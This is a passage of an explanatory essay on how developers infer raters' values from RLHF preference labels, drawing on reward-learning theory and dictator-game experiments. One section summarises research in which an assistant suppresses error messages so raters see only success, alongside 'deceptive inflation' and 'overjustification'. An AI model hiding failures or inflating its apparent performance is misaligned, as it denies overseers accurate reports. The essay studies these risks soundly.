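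One prompt isn't enough to produce an estimate for the dataset, and the small shift has several possible explanations. The raters may have had little personal stake in which response the system gave. They also answered the world question immediately after the personal one, so some may have repeated their answers. Finally, the personal question asked about values as well as tastes, so raters could already have been considering other people when they answered it. One rater explained her personal ranking by saying that people's bodies, cultures and budgets differ.

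OpenAI provides a second comparison, between people's preferences and its written rules, the Model Spec. It had a language model rank the same responses according to these rules, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The two rankings differed in both the question asked and who answered it, so the remaining 20% can't be attributed to the question alone. OpenAI also warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

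A cleaner experiment would assign the personal and public questions to raters at random and ask some of them the same question twice, because raters' judgements can change even when the question doesn't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

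Even a perfect version of this experiment would leave λ undetermined. Suppose Carla's fitted weights are (2.1, 0.9) under the personal question and (2.5, 2.5) under the public one, with β = 1 both times. The difference is (0.4, 1.6), and its ratio of 1 to 4 correctly shows how she thinks beginners trade depth against plain language. Her private weights could be (2, 0.5), with λ at 0.2 under the personal question and 1 under the public one. They could equally be (2.1, 0.9), with λ at 0 and 0.8 respectively. The developer can tell these apart only by assuming that one of the questions fixed λ at a known value, for example that Carla ignored everyone else when asked what she preferred.

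## What must be assumed about how raters choose

Before a developer can assume a value for Carla's λ, she has to assume how Carla turns her values into choices. The labels don't even establish that β, Carla's choice consistency, is positive. A rater with weights (−2, −0.5) and β = −1 dislikes both depth and plain language and tends to pick whichever option she values less. Her choice probabilities are exactly those of a rater with weights (2, 0.5) and β = 1, so the comparisons fit both descriptions equally well. Any sensible developer would reject the first description, but she would have to rely on general knowledge about people to do so.

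### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem arises much more generally. They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy covering every situation. The planner contains all her good judgment, biases and mistakes. To learn her values, an observer must separate the policy into these two parts. They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so the difficulty can't come from a lack of data.

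Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. This pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Watching her in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because the same pairing works in all of them.

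An obvious response is that a planner which ignores what its owner wants is a contrived explanation, and that observers should prefer simpler ones. The second step tests this idea. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that predicts the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

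- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her policy regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the largest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks the smallest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines.

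The third step starts from a pair that sensible people would accept and reverses both parts, so that the person has the opposite values and acts against them. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite, the same ambiguity that arose above with β = −1.

The last step is the claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. A sensible account has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are mistakes, so an account that adopts one view contains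 information that isn't in the behaviour.

The conclusion holds without this conjecture, because the absurd pairs are already near the minimum complexity and the sensible pair can't be much simpler. A more serious qualification is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short. The proofs apply to languages that express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking a maximum, in a few lines.

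### How people manage anyway

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

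Their example is a poker player called Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. Both motives lead her to call, although they are exact opposites in this situation. An observer would normally tell them apart by watching what Alice does after she glimpses Bob's cards. But even if she wanted to lose, a strange enough planner would make her act like a money-maximiser then too. The observer dismisses this possibility by assuming that people don't work that way, which is a normative assumption.

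Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. If she were a computer program, one version of her would calculate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour, and someone reading the code could tell them apart. The reader would still have to know what the variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

Shared assumptions make inference workable, but they may still be false. If most people overlook the same bias, they will misread one another in the same way. A developer also can't get all her assumptions from people's judgements about each other, because those judgements are more behaviour to interpret, so she has to supply some herself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the usual assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise, too strong because human errors are often systematic. A preference for simplicity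 is too weak. Reward learning needs assumptions somewhere between these two, and researchers have examined several.

### Whether raters judge results or decisions

The Bradley–Terry rule needs a value for each option, and when an option unfolds over time there is more than one candidate. Most work on reward learning uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip the rater sees. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead respond to regret, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part,

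regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best total reward still available from a given position.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and each step has a reward of −1, so V(start) = −5. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who follows partial return picks each half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, a rater who follows regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

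Suppose that raters follow regret but the developer assumes partial return. She must explain the 98% using only the rewards inside the clips, so she fits a reward of 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away, up to an arbitrary constant. The fitted function describes a rater who dislikes walking in one direction, but the rater actually minds only the time taken. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this happens in general. The developer learns each action's "optimal advantage", meaning how much it loses relative to the best action available, and mistakes it for reward.

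The mistake often does little harm to the trained system. If the developer learns the optimal advantage exactly, treating it as reward leads to the same best policies, and Knox and colleagues offer this as a reason why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice. If the learned advantage contains errors, the system can acquire a spurious incentive to finish a task early or to avoid finishing it. But even when the robot behaves perfectly, the fitted function wrongly describes what the rater values. If someone moves the goal to the other side of the robot, the fitted function still rewards moving in the old direction, while the rater, who dislikes delay, now prefers the new one.

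Knox and colleagues also prove a result about identifiability. If raters follow regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of a given length determine which policies are best, whether or not the raters make errors. Partial return doesn't guarantee this, for three reasons:

- Without errors, raters who follow partial return reveal only an order of outcomes, which may not settle whether a gamble is worth taking.
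- Adding a constant to the reward for every step cancels out when the clips have equal length, although it can change the best policy. If each step earned the robot 1 point and didn't cost it 1, the robot would do best never to reach the goal, but raters would make the same choices.
- With clips of a single step, the labels contain no information about how heavily the rater discounts later rewards.

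These results are compatible with the more favourable theorems of Skalse and colleagues, which assume that the discount rate is known and that raters can compare fragments of different lengths. These results also treat two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same best policies, so even the theorem about regret doesn't show that tradeoff weights can be recovered.

To find out which rule people follow, the researchers taught participants a delivery game. A van on a 10-by-10 grid earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. After excluding those who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the game fixed the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every route. Regret predicted the preferences better,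 with an error of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return. Guessing 50% every time would give an error of 0.69.

Regret therefore described these participants' choices better, although neither rule predicted them very closely. Both rules led to near-optimal driving with large training sets, but regret did so more often with small ones. The researchers gave the participants their goal, so the experiment shows how people judge progress towards an assigned goal, but not how they apply their own values.

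Another approach is to get raters to choose the way the model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each clip, trained others to apply the rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Showing people the numbers and training them both led them to follow either rule closely. Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Changing the question had significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

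A developer who trains raters to follow a rule on one kind of task can't assume that they will follow it on another. When the researchers asked trained participants to apply their rule in a new domain, those trained on one of the rules no longer followed it, possibly because the task was too tiring.

The distinction matters less when a rater compares single answers from a language model, because most such comparisons treat each answer as a one-step decision. It matters again when she judges one turn in a longer conversation. She may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because she expects a better answer afterwards. A developer who attributes that preference entirely to the reply itself will conclude that she likes being asked questions.

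### What raters believe happened

A rater chooses based on what she believes each option contains, which may be wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only part of a system's behaviour. In one example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the second installation fails. In one version, the log shows the error. In the other, the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the rater sees only that the first installation succeeded. She scores a success at 1 and an error at −5, so she values the version with the visible error at −4 and the version with the hidden error at 1. With β = 1, she picks the version with the hidden error more than 99% of the time.

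Lang and colleagues model such a rater as having beliefs about how probable each possible course of events is, given what she saw. She follows the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to the average value under those beliefs. A developer who ignores the beliefs and fits an ordinary reward model gets a model that scores behaviour by how good it looks to the rater. In the example, the developer would conclude that the rater dislikes error messages, when in fact she dislikes errors.

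Training on this reward can cause two kinds of bad behaviour. In "deceptive inflation", the system makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best system, and so appears better. In "overjustification", the system performs worse at its actual task in order to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, a system that scores best on appearance but isn't truly the best must do at least one of these.

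If the developer knows the rater's beliefs, she can build them into the model. A proof-of-concept experiment suggests that this can improve results, but it doesn't always recover the rater's values. Suppose a rater who sees a log without errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant left the system untouched, worth u, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, worth f. Her comparisons with options of known value show that she scores this log at −1, so 0.8u + 0.2f = −1. Values of u = 0 and f = −5 fit, but so do u = −1.25 and f = 0, which would mean that she doesn't mind hidden failures. If another display shows her clearly that the system is untouched, the developer can infer u from her choices there and then calculate f. Lang and colleagues prove that in some settings the remaining ambiguity disappears, while in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad decisions.

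A rater's beliefs create the same kind of difficulty as altruism when the developer doesn't know them. The choice depends on the product of probability and value, just as it depends on the product of λ and the audience's weights. Even if u is known to be 0, a probability of 20% and a value of −5 give the same score as a probability of 50% and a value of −2.

### What raters believe the system can do

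Raters may also hold beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, and the inland road is better for one that makes mistakes. In the paper's model, the rater judges each action by what would follow if the car drove as well as she believes it can.

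Suppose two raters both value the time saved on the cliff road at 2 points and a crash at −100. One thinks the car has a 1% chance of crashing there. The cliff road is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 point more to her, and with β = 1 she picks it 73% of the time. The other thinks the chance is 3%, which makes the road worth 1 point less, so she picks it 27% of the time. A developer who assumes both believe 1% will infer that the second rater values a crash at −300 and cares three times as much about safety as the first, although the two have identical values.

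The experiment with people tested whether beliefs of this kind change choices. Before participants compared videos of fast and cautious driving, the researchers showed one group a car driving well and another a car drifting across lanes and crashing, while a third group saw no video. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the bad driving chose more cautiously than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beliefs about the system can change preferences, but weak evidence of how much they change them in ordinary labelling.

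The same paper tested the consequences in a simulation where an agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, making random moves at a fixed rate. When the agent made no random moves, labels from a simulated rater who correctly believed this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the rater believed half the moves were random. When half the moves really were random, the correct belief again did better, at −7.36 against −8.45. But when 10% were random, the correct belief did worse than the mistaken belief that none were. Dandekar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss from a mistaken belief, but only for raters who never err and an agent that follows every label.

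One recommendation is to tell raters about the system's known limitations, or to show them its latest behaviour at intervals during labelling. Explaining the limitations may be difficult if raters lack the technical knowledge to use the information. Either approach would also help a developer interpret the labels, because she would know more about what raters believed when they chose.

Raters can also change their answers when they think a system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people did this, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. Such raters' labels record what they want the system to learn, which may not be what they would choose for themselves.

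### Whether there is a stable preference to find

All of these models assume that the rater has a preference before she is asked. Survey researchers have doubted this since at least 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They distinguish "non-attitudes", where a rater answers without holding any opinion, from preferences that she constructs on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

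A constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations occur to her each time, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But the Bradley–Terry model would give the same result for someone who has no opinion and picks A in 75% of cases because of A's wording or position. Suppose a rater doesn't care how a political answer is phrased and picks the longer one to get the task over with. If neutral answers are longer, the reward model may learn that she values neutrality.

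Removing inconsistent raters flipped the harm verdicts mentioned earlier for 18.6% of prompts and moved Ghafouri and colleagues' average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had erred at random in both directions, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged, so a shift of this size suggests that they leaned in a particular direction. It doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. A consistency filter can also remove people whose views differ from the majority's, and someone can have a real concern about harm without being able to give it the same rating twice.

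Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks for developers to build into a dataset. Repeating an item in a later session helps to detect non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. Rewording an item without changing its meaning reveals preferences that depend on the framing, and randomising the order of the answers shows whether raters simply favour a position. A developer might exclude non-attitudes, but she should improve the question if its wording drives the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be most stable when one response is clearly better, and least stable for contested judgements about values.

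A rater's preference could also be stable under one set of working conditions but different under another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that strain causes such a shift and proposes a way to test this, but nobody has yet measured the shift. The effect sizes in the paper are thresholds for a future audit. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary answers.

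Suppose a rater prefers a warmly reassuring answer to a measured one 40% of the time when rested and 70% of the time under strain. If half of her labels come from each state, the data will show a 55% preference for reassurance. Collecting more labels in the same way would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to her rested rate of 40%. If strain pushed different raters in different directions, the effects could cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if raters with the same employer and workload all shifted the same way. Those raters would also agree with each other, so checking for agreement wouldn't reveal the shift.

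### Which raters see which prompts

Even raters with stable preferences and accurate beliefs can produce misleading data, depending on which raters see which options. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a comparison like a medical trial. The prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. The developer observes each rater's choice for a few pairs and wants to know what raters would have chosen for all the others. The paper lists assumptions that together allow the developer to infer those choices.

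The first assumption, consistency, is that the recorded label is the choice this rater would make when given this pair. The second, unconfoundedness, is that nothing unobserved affects both which pairs she sees and what she prefers. Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own prompts, as chatbot users do. In the paper's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do.

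Suppose experts pick the technical answer to a specialised question 80% of the time and other users pick it 30% of the time. If half of all users are experts and the developer assigns prompts at random, the technical answer wins 55% of the comparisons. If users write their own prompts and 90% of the specialised ones come from experts, it wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The reward model then learns to favour technical answers to specialised questions, though part of that preference comes from who asked them. A patient who asks the trained system one of these questions may get an answer she can't understand.

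Developers can assign prompts at random, or record each rater's expertise and analyse the groups separately. The second method works only if every group has some chance of seeing every kind of pair. If no layperson rates a specialised answer, developers can't learn from the data what laypeople think of one. Under random assignment, raters still have real differences, and the developer still has to decide how to combine their judgments.

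The third assumption, positivity, is that every combination of prompt and responses could occur in the data. No dataset comes close to this for free text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the text with a list of features, such as topic, tone and length. They assume that these features capture everything about the text that affects the rater's judgement, and that every combination of them can occur. Even this is hard to satisfy, because complete answers are rarely short. The data may contain too few answers that are both short and complete to separate the effect of length from that of completeness. This is the earlier problem of pairs that all make the same trade-off, but here it comes from how language models write.

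The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. Readers may want a summary to be much more concise than a story. A single weight for conciseness would average over these two preferences and might describe neither. To use a weighted sum of attributes, the developer must either assume that preferences don't vary in this way or fit separate weights for each kind of task.

The same requirement applies to the audience. If Carla pictures beginners whenever a prompt is about household budgeting and experts whenever it is about statistics, topic and audience always change together. She picks the deeper response 32% of the time on budgeting prompts and 82% of the time on statistics prompts, and a developer could easily conclude that she likes plain language in budgeting and depth in statistics. To find out whether the topic or the audience causes the difference, the developer needs comparisons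 in which a beginner asks about statistics and an expert asks about budgeting.

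## Choice experiments that separate self-interest from concern for others

Researchers can separate the effects of a person's own interests from those of other people's interests only if the two vary independently, as with topic and audience. Experimental economists have done this with money. They show each subject exactly what every choice pays the subject and what it pays someone else, and they change the rate at which the subject can trade one payoff for the other.

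### Dividing money at different prices

In the ordinary dictator game, giving a stranger one dollar always costs one dollar. The modified version varies this price. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked students to divide, for example, 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed to an anonymous stranger. A point was worth 10 cents. Each point the subject gave up provided two for the stranger, so the price of giving was 0.5. Across tasks, the price ranged from 0.25 to 4. The experimenters then picked one task at random and paid out according to the subject's decision, so she had a reason to take every task seriously.

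Economists usually describe such choices with this utility function:

U = [α·self^ρ + (1−α)·other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here "self" and "other" are the two payoffs, and α is the weight on oneself. A subject with α = 1/2 weights the stranger's payoff the same as her own, and one with α = 1 ignores it. The parameter ρ, which can't exceed 1, sets the tradeoff between equality and total payoff. At ρ = 1 the function is a weighted sum, equivalent to the linear altruism model with λ = (1−α)/α. Lower values of ρ mean more inequality aversion, and as ρ approaches −∞ only the smaller of the two payoffs counts. When α = 1/2, economists call preferences with ρ = 1 utilitarian and those in the −∞ limit Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. At ρ = 0, the subject spends a fixed share of her budget on each person.

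### Why one price is not enough

Suppose a subject divides $10 at a price of 1 and keeps $8. She may put a lot of weight on herself, or she may put somewhat less weight on herself but also be less averse to inequality. If p is the price of giving, the division that maximises her utility satisfies

self/other = [αp/(1−α)]^(1/(1−ρ))

She kept four times as much as she gave, so the right-hand side must equal 4 at p = 1. For every ρ below 1, some α makes it equal 4. The table shows the choices of three people whose ρ and α meet this condition, at two other prices and with a budget of $10 each time.

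| Parameters | Keeps when giving $1 costs $0.25 | Keeps when it costs $1 | Keeps when it costs $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.67, ρ = 0.5 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $9.41 |
| α = 0.80, ρ = 0 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| α = 0.94, ρ = −1 | $8.89 | $8.00 | $6.67 |

The first person gives generously when giving is cheap, because her sacrifice then adds a lot to the total. The third spends more of her budget on the stranger when giving is expensive, to stop the gap between them from widening.

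With two prices, the experimenter can solve for both parameters. When the price falls from $1 to $0.25, the first person goes from keeping $8 and giving $2 to keeping $5 and giving $20. The ratio of her payoff to the stranger's falls from 4 to 0.25, a factor of 16. In the formula, a fourfold change in price changes the ratio by a factor of 4^(1/(1−ρ)), whatever α is. Setting this equal to 16 gives ρ = 0.5. Her 4-to-1 split at a price of $1 then gives α/(1−α) = 4^0.5 = 2, so α = 2/3.

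Real subjects make errors, so researchers collect more than two choices and estimate the parameters that best fit those choices. They can't estimate ρ for some subjects, however many choices they collect. Someone who keeps everything at every price has α = 1, and her choices would be the same for any ρ.

### Whether the choices are consistent

Estimating α and ρ makes sense only if a subject is maximising something. Economists check this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (the "GARP" in Andreoni and Miller's title), which rules out certain contradictions between choices.

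Suppose a subject has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her or 1 to the stranger. She keeps 15 points and gives 35. In another task, the 40 tokens are each worth 1 point to her or 3 to the stranger, and she keeps 35 points and gives 15. In each task, she could have chosen the division from the other task and had a third of her tokens left over. No utility function that increases with both payoffs would lead to both choices. She scores about 0.67 on a standard index of consistency, where 1 is perfectly consistent, meaning that she wasted at most a third of her budget through contradictory choices.

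Only 18 of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects violated any of the consistency conditions, and only 3 scored below 0.95. The test was reasonably demanding, because 78% of simulated subjects who chose at random contradicted themselves on the eight tasks that most students faced, and 95% did on the eleven tasks that the rest faced.

Passing the test means that some stable utility function can account for a person's choices, and how her choices respond to prices then shows which one. Passing doesn't show that she is altruistic, since a perfectly selfish person passes too.

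### How much people differ

Many of Andreoni and Miller's subjects followed a simple rule exactly. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it. The researchers had only 8 or 11 choices from each person, so they sorted everyone else into three groups by the nearest rule and estimated one α and one ρ for each group. The nearly selfish group had α = 0.76 and ρ = 0.62, the near-equalisers had α = 0.65 and ρ = −0.35, and the group closest to maximising the total payoff had α = 0.58 and ρ = 0.67.

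Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected many more choices from each person so that they could estimate parameters for individuals. Each of 76 Berkeley students made 50 choices, each time clicking on the division she wanted along a line drawn by a computer. All 25,000 simulated random choosers made some contradictory choices, and their consistency scores averaged 0.60. Most students also made some contradictory choices, but 54 of them scored above 0.90.

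Twenty students kept everything. The researchers estimated parameters for 45 of the others, after excluding those who were too inconsistent or kept nearly everything. Of the 45, 22 leaned towards a larger total (ρ between 0.1 and 0.9) and 14 leaned towards equality (moderately negative ρ). The behaviour of the other nine was close to utilitarian, Rawlsian or fixed-share.

Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, ran the same kind of experiment with 1,002 members of an online survey panel, who also made 50 choices each. They came from 47 states and were aged 19 to 91. Their average consistency score was 0.86, and on average they kept about 65% of the tokens. For 33% of them the researchers couldn't reject α = 1/2, and for 15% they couldn't reject α = 1. Failing to reject a value doesn't establish it, because an inconsistent subject's choices may be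 compatible with a wide range of values.

About 28% of the panel significantly favoured a larger total, and 24% significantly favoured smaller differences. The median ρ was −0.18, but the mean was −2.64 because some estimates were extremely low. After controlling for demographic characteristics and state, the researchers found that subjects who favoured a larger total were less likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, so ρ seems to measure something that also matters outside the experiment.

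Demographic and economic characteristics together explained only about 4% of the variation in α. If raters differ as much as these subjects did, a developer can't infer a rater's altruism from her age, sex and income, and a single average would be wrong for most raters.

The function also can't describe a person who wants someone else to have less. Andreoni and Miller tested for this with 34 of their subjects. They fixed the number of tokens that each subject and a stranger would receive, then let the subject choose how much every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A subject who values both payoffs should always choose 10 cents. Eight chose less at least once, mostly when the stranger had more tokens. They gave up their own money to narrow the gap between the payoffs, which no α between 0 and 1 can explain.

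### When the weight on oneself stops mattering

Even for people who fit the function well, α can be impossible to recover. As ρ approaches −∞, the exponent 1/(1−ρ) in the formula for self/other approaches 0, so the ratio approaches 1 and the subject equalises the payoffs whatever α is. In this limit, only the smaller payoff counts towards utility, so an equal division is best.

The problem starts well before the limit. The next table gives the amount that a subject keeps out of $10 at a price of 1:

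| Weight on oneself | Keeps if ρ = 0 | Keeps if ρ = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| α = 0.75 | $7.50 | $5.27 |
| α = 0.95 | $9.50 | $5.73 |
| α = 0.99 | $9.90 | $6.13 |

At ρ = −9, there is only a 27-cent difference between the choices of someone who weighs both people equally and those of someone who weighs herself three times as heavily as the other person. A few careless clicks could therefore move the estimate from one weighting to the other.

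*Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences* (Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa, 2022) found this instability in real data when it re-estimated the parameters of the Berkeley students and of 687 people in a later experiment. One student divided the money almost equally, with a few choices tilted slightly in their own favour, and the usual function gave an α of 0.76. Two other students kept clearly different shares but had almost the same estimates, 0.99 and 1.00.

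Their remedy is to change how the weights enter the function when ρ is negative:

U = [α^(1−ρ)·self^ρ + (1−α)^(1−ρ)·other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With the new function, the ratio of the two payoffs at a price of 1 is α/(1−α) for every negative ρ. As ρ approaches −∞, the subject keeps this ratio at any price, so α = 0.8 describes someone who always takes four times as much as she gives. The usual function cannot describe such a person in this limit, and to approximate her choices at ρ = −9 it would need an α of about 0.999999. Under the new function, the student who divides almost equally has an α of 0.53, and the other two students have 0.80 and 0.92.

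The new estimates are more stable and easier to interpret, but they don't come from better information about the students. Except at the limit, each pair of parameters in one function has a counterpart in the other that leads to the same choices, so the data can't determine whether the first student's "real" weight is 0.76 or 0.53. A researcher who reports α has to report which function it belongs to.

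Inukai and colleagues also question whether ρ measures a tradeoff between equality and total payoff. Researchers normally interpret an extremely negative ρ as a strong concern for equality. But the person who always takes four times as much as she gives also has an extremely negative ρ, because she keeps a constant, though very unequal, ratio between the payoffs.

### Adding a third person, or removing the chooser's stake

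When only two people are involved, a subject who reduces inequality usually also changes her own payoff. The published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) therefore adds tasks in which the subject divides money between herself and two strangers, with a separate price for giving to each stranger.

Suppose she has $10, keeps $6 and spends the other $4 on the strangers. Each dollar she spends gives the first stranger $1 or the second stranger $2. If she wants the largest total, she spends all $4 on the second stranger, who receives $8. If she wants the strangers to have equal amounts, each receives $2.67, for a total of $5.33. She gives up $4 either way, so self-interest can't explain which division she chooses. How much she keeps as prices change shows her tradeoff between herself and others, and how she divides the rest shows her tradeoff between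 the two strangers.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, in *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, estimated both tradeoffs and found that each ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian across subjects. The two were strongly correlated, so people who favoured equality when their own money was at stake also tended to favour it between strangers. One is therefore a reasonable rough guide to the other, but the two may differ in any given person.

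In a spectator design, the chooser divides money between other people, and her own pay is the same whatever she decides. Researchers can learn from her choices how she weighs those people against each other and how much inequality she accepts between them, but they can't learn α, because she never has to give anything up. To learn both, a researcher needs some choices with a personal stake and some without. Researchers can also make people impartial by having them choose behind a veil of ignorance, before they know whose payoff they will get, but those choices also depend on people's attitudes to risk.

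### Learning how a decision maker weighs many people

A public official who decides whether to close schools is in roughly the position of a spectator, if she is acting in the public interest. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask whether an observer could infer from such decisions how she weighs the people affected. They extend the α and ρ function to any number of people:

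W = [w₁u₁^ρ + w₂u₂^ρ + … + w_d·u_d^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Each u is one person's utility from the decision and must be positive. Each w is the weight the official puts on that person, and the weights add up to 1. The observer knows everyone's utilities and sees which of two options the official prefers.

Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and the other gives them 4 each. An official who chooses the equal option may weigh both people equally and be averse to inequality. With equal weights and ρ = 0, for example, the options are worth 3 and 4. Or she may be indifferent to inequality but care less about the first person. With ρ = 1 and a weight of 0.3 on the first person, the options are worth 3.4 and 4.

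The observer can distinguish these explanations by swapping the two people, so that the unequal option gives the first person 1 and the second person 9. The inequality-averse official still chooses 4 each. The official who cares less about the first person now values the unequal option at 6.6 and chooses it. Varying who gains and who loses separates the weights from inequality aversion, much as varying the price separates α from ρ.

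Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the weights, the number of comparisons needed for accurate predictions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the observer has to learn the weights too, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. They prove similar results for an official who sometimes errs, including one who errs more often when options are nearly equal in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

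These guarantees limit how often the learned function will get a new comparison wrong, but they don't ensure that its weights and ρ are close to the official's. At the limits where only the worst-off or only the best-off person counts, the weights drop out of the function, as α does in the two-person case.

The experiments separately tested whether the method could recover the parameters, using a simulated official. The researchers took utility functions that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipients. They chose the weights and ρ, generated noisy comparisons and tried to recover these values. More data brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones. The estimates of ρ varied more when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, possibly because changing a negative ρ affects the fit less. The results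 are encouraging evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but nobody appears to have used it yet to infer a real official's values. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family of functions to judge how well voting rules serve voters, rather than to learn the function from someone's decisions.

### From money to text

In all of these designs, the researcher knows what every option is worth to everyone affected. The main obstacle to copying them is that a developer comparing texts doesn't know this, although the developer can still use the idea of a price.

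Carla's private weights on technical depth and plain language are (2, 0.5), and the beginners' are (0.5, 2). When she chooses response B over response A, she gives up 1 point and the beginners gain 3.5, a ratio of about 0.29. In another pair, one response is a point deeper and a point less plain than the other. If she chooses the plainer response, she gives up 1.5 points and the beginners gain 1.5, a ratio of 1. With λ = 0.5, she leans towards the plainer response in the first pair and the deeper one in the second. A developer who knew both sets of payoffs could conclude from these choices that λ lies between 0.29 and 1, and could narrow the range by adding pairs with other ratios.

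But the developer is trying to find out Carla's own payoffs. It could estimate the audience's payoffs by asking beginners to score the responses, but it has to infer Carla's from choices that affect nobody else. A rater who judges answers for other people isn't a pure spectator either, because even if her pay doesn't depend on which answer she picks, she reads both and may favour the one she enjoys more.

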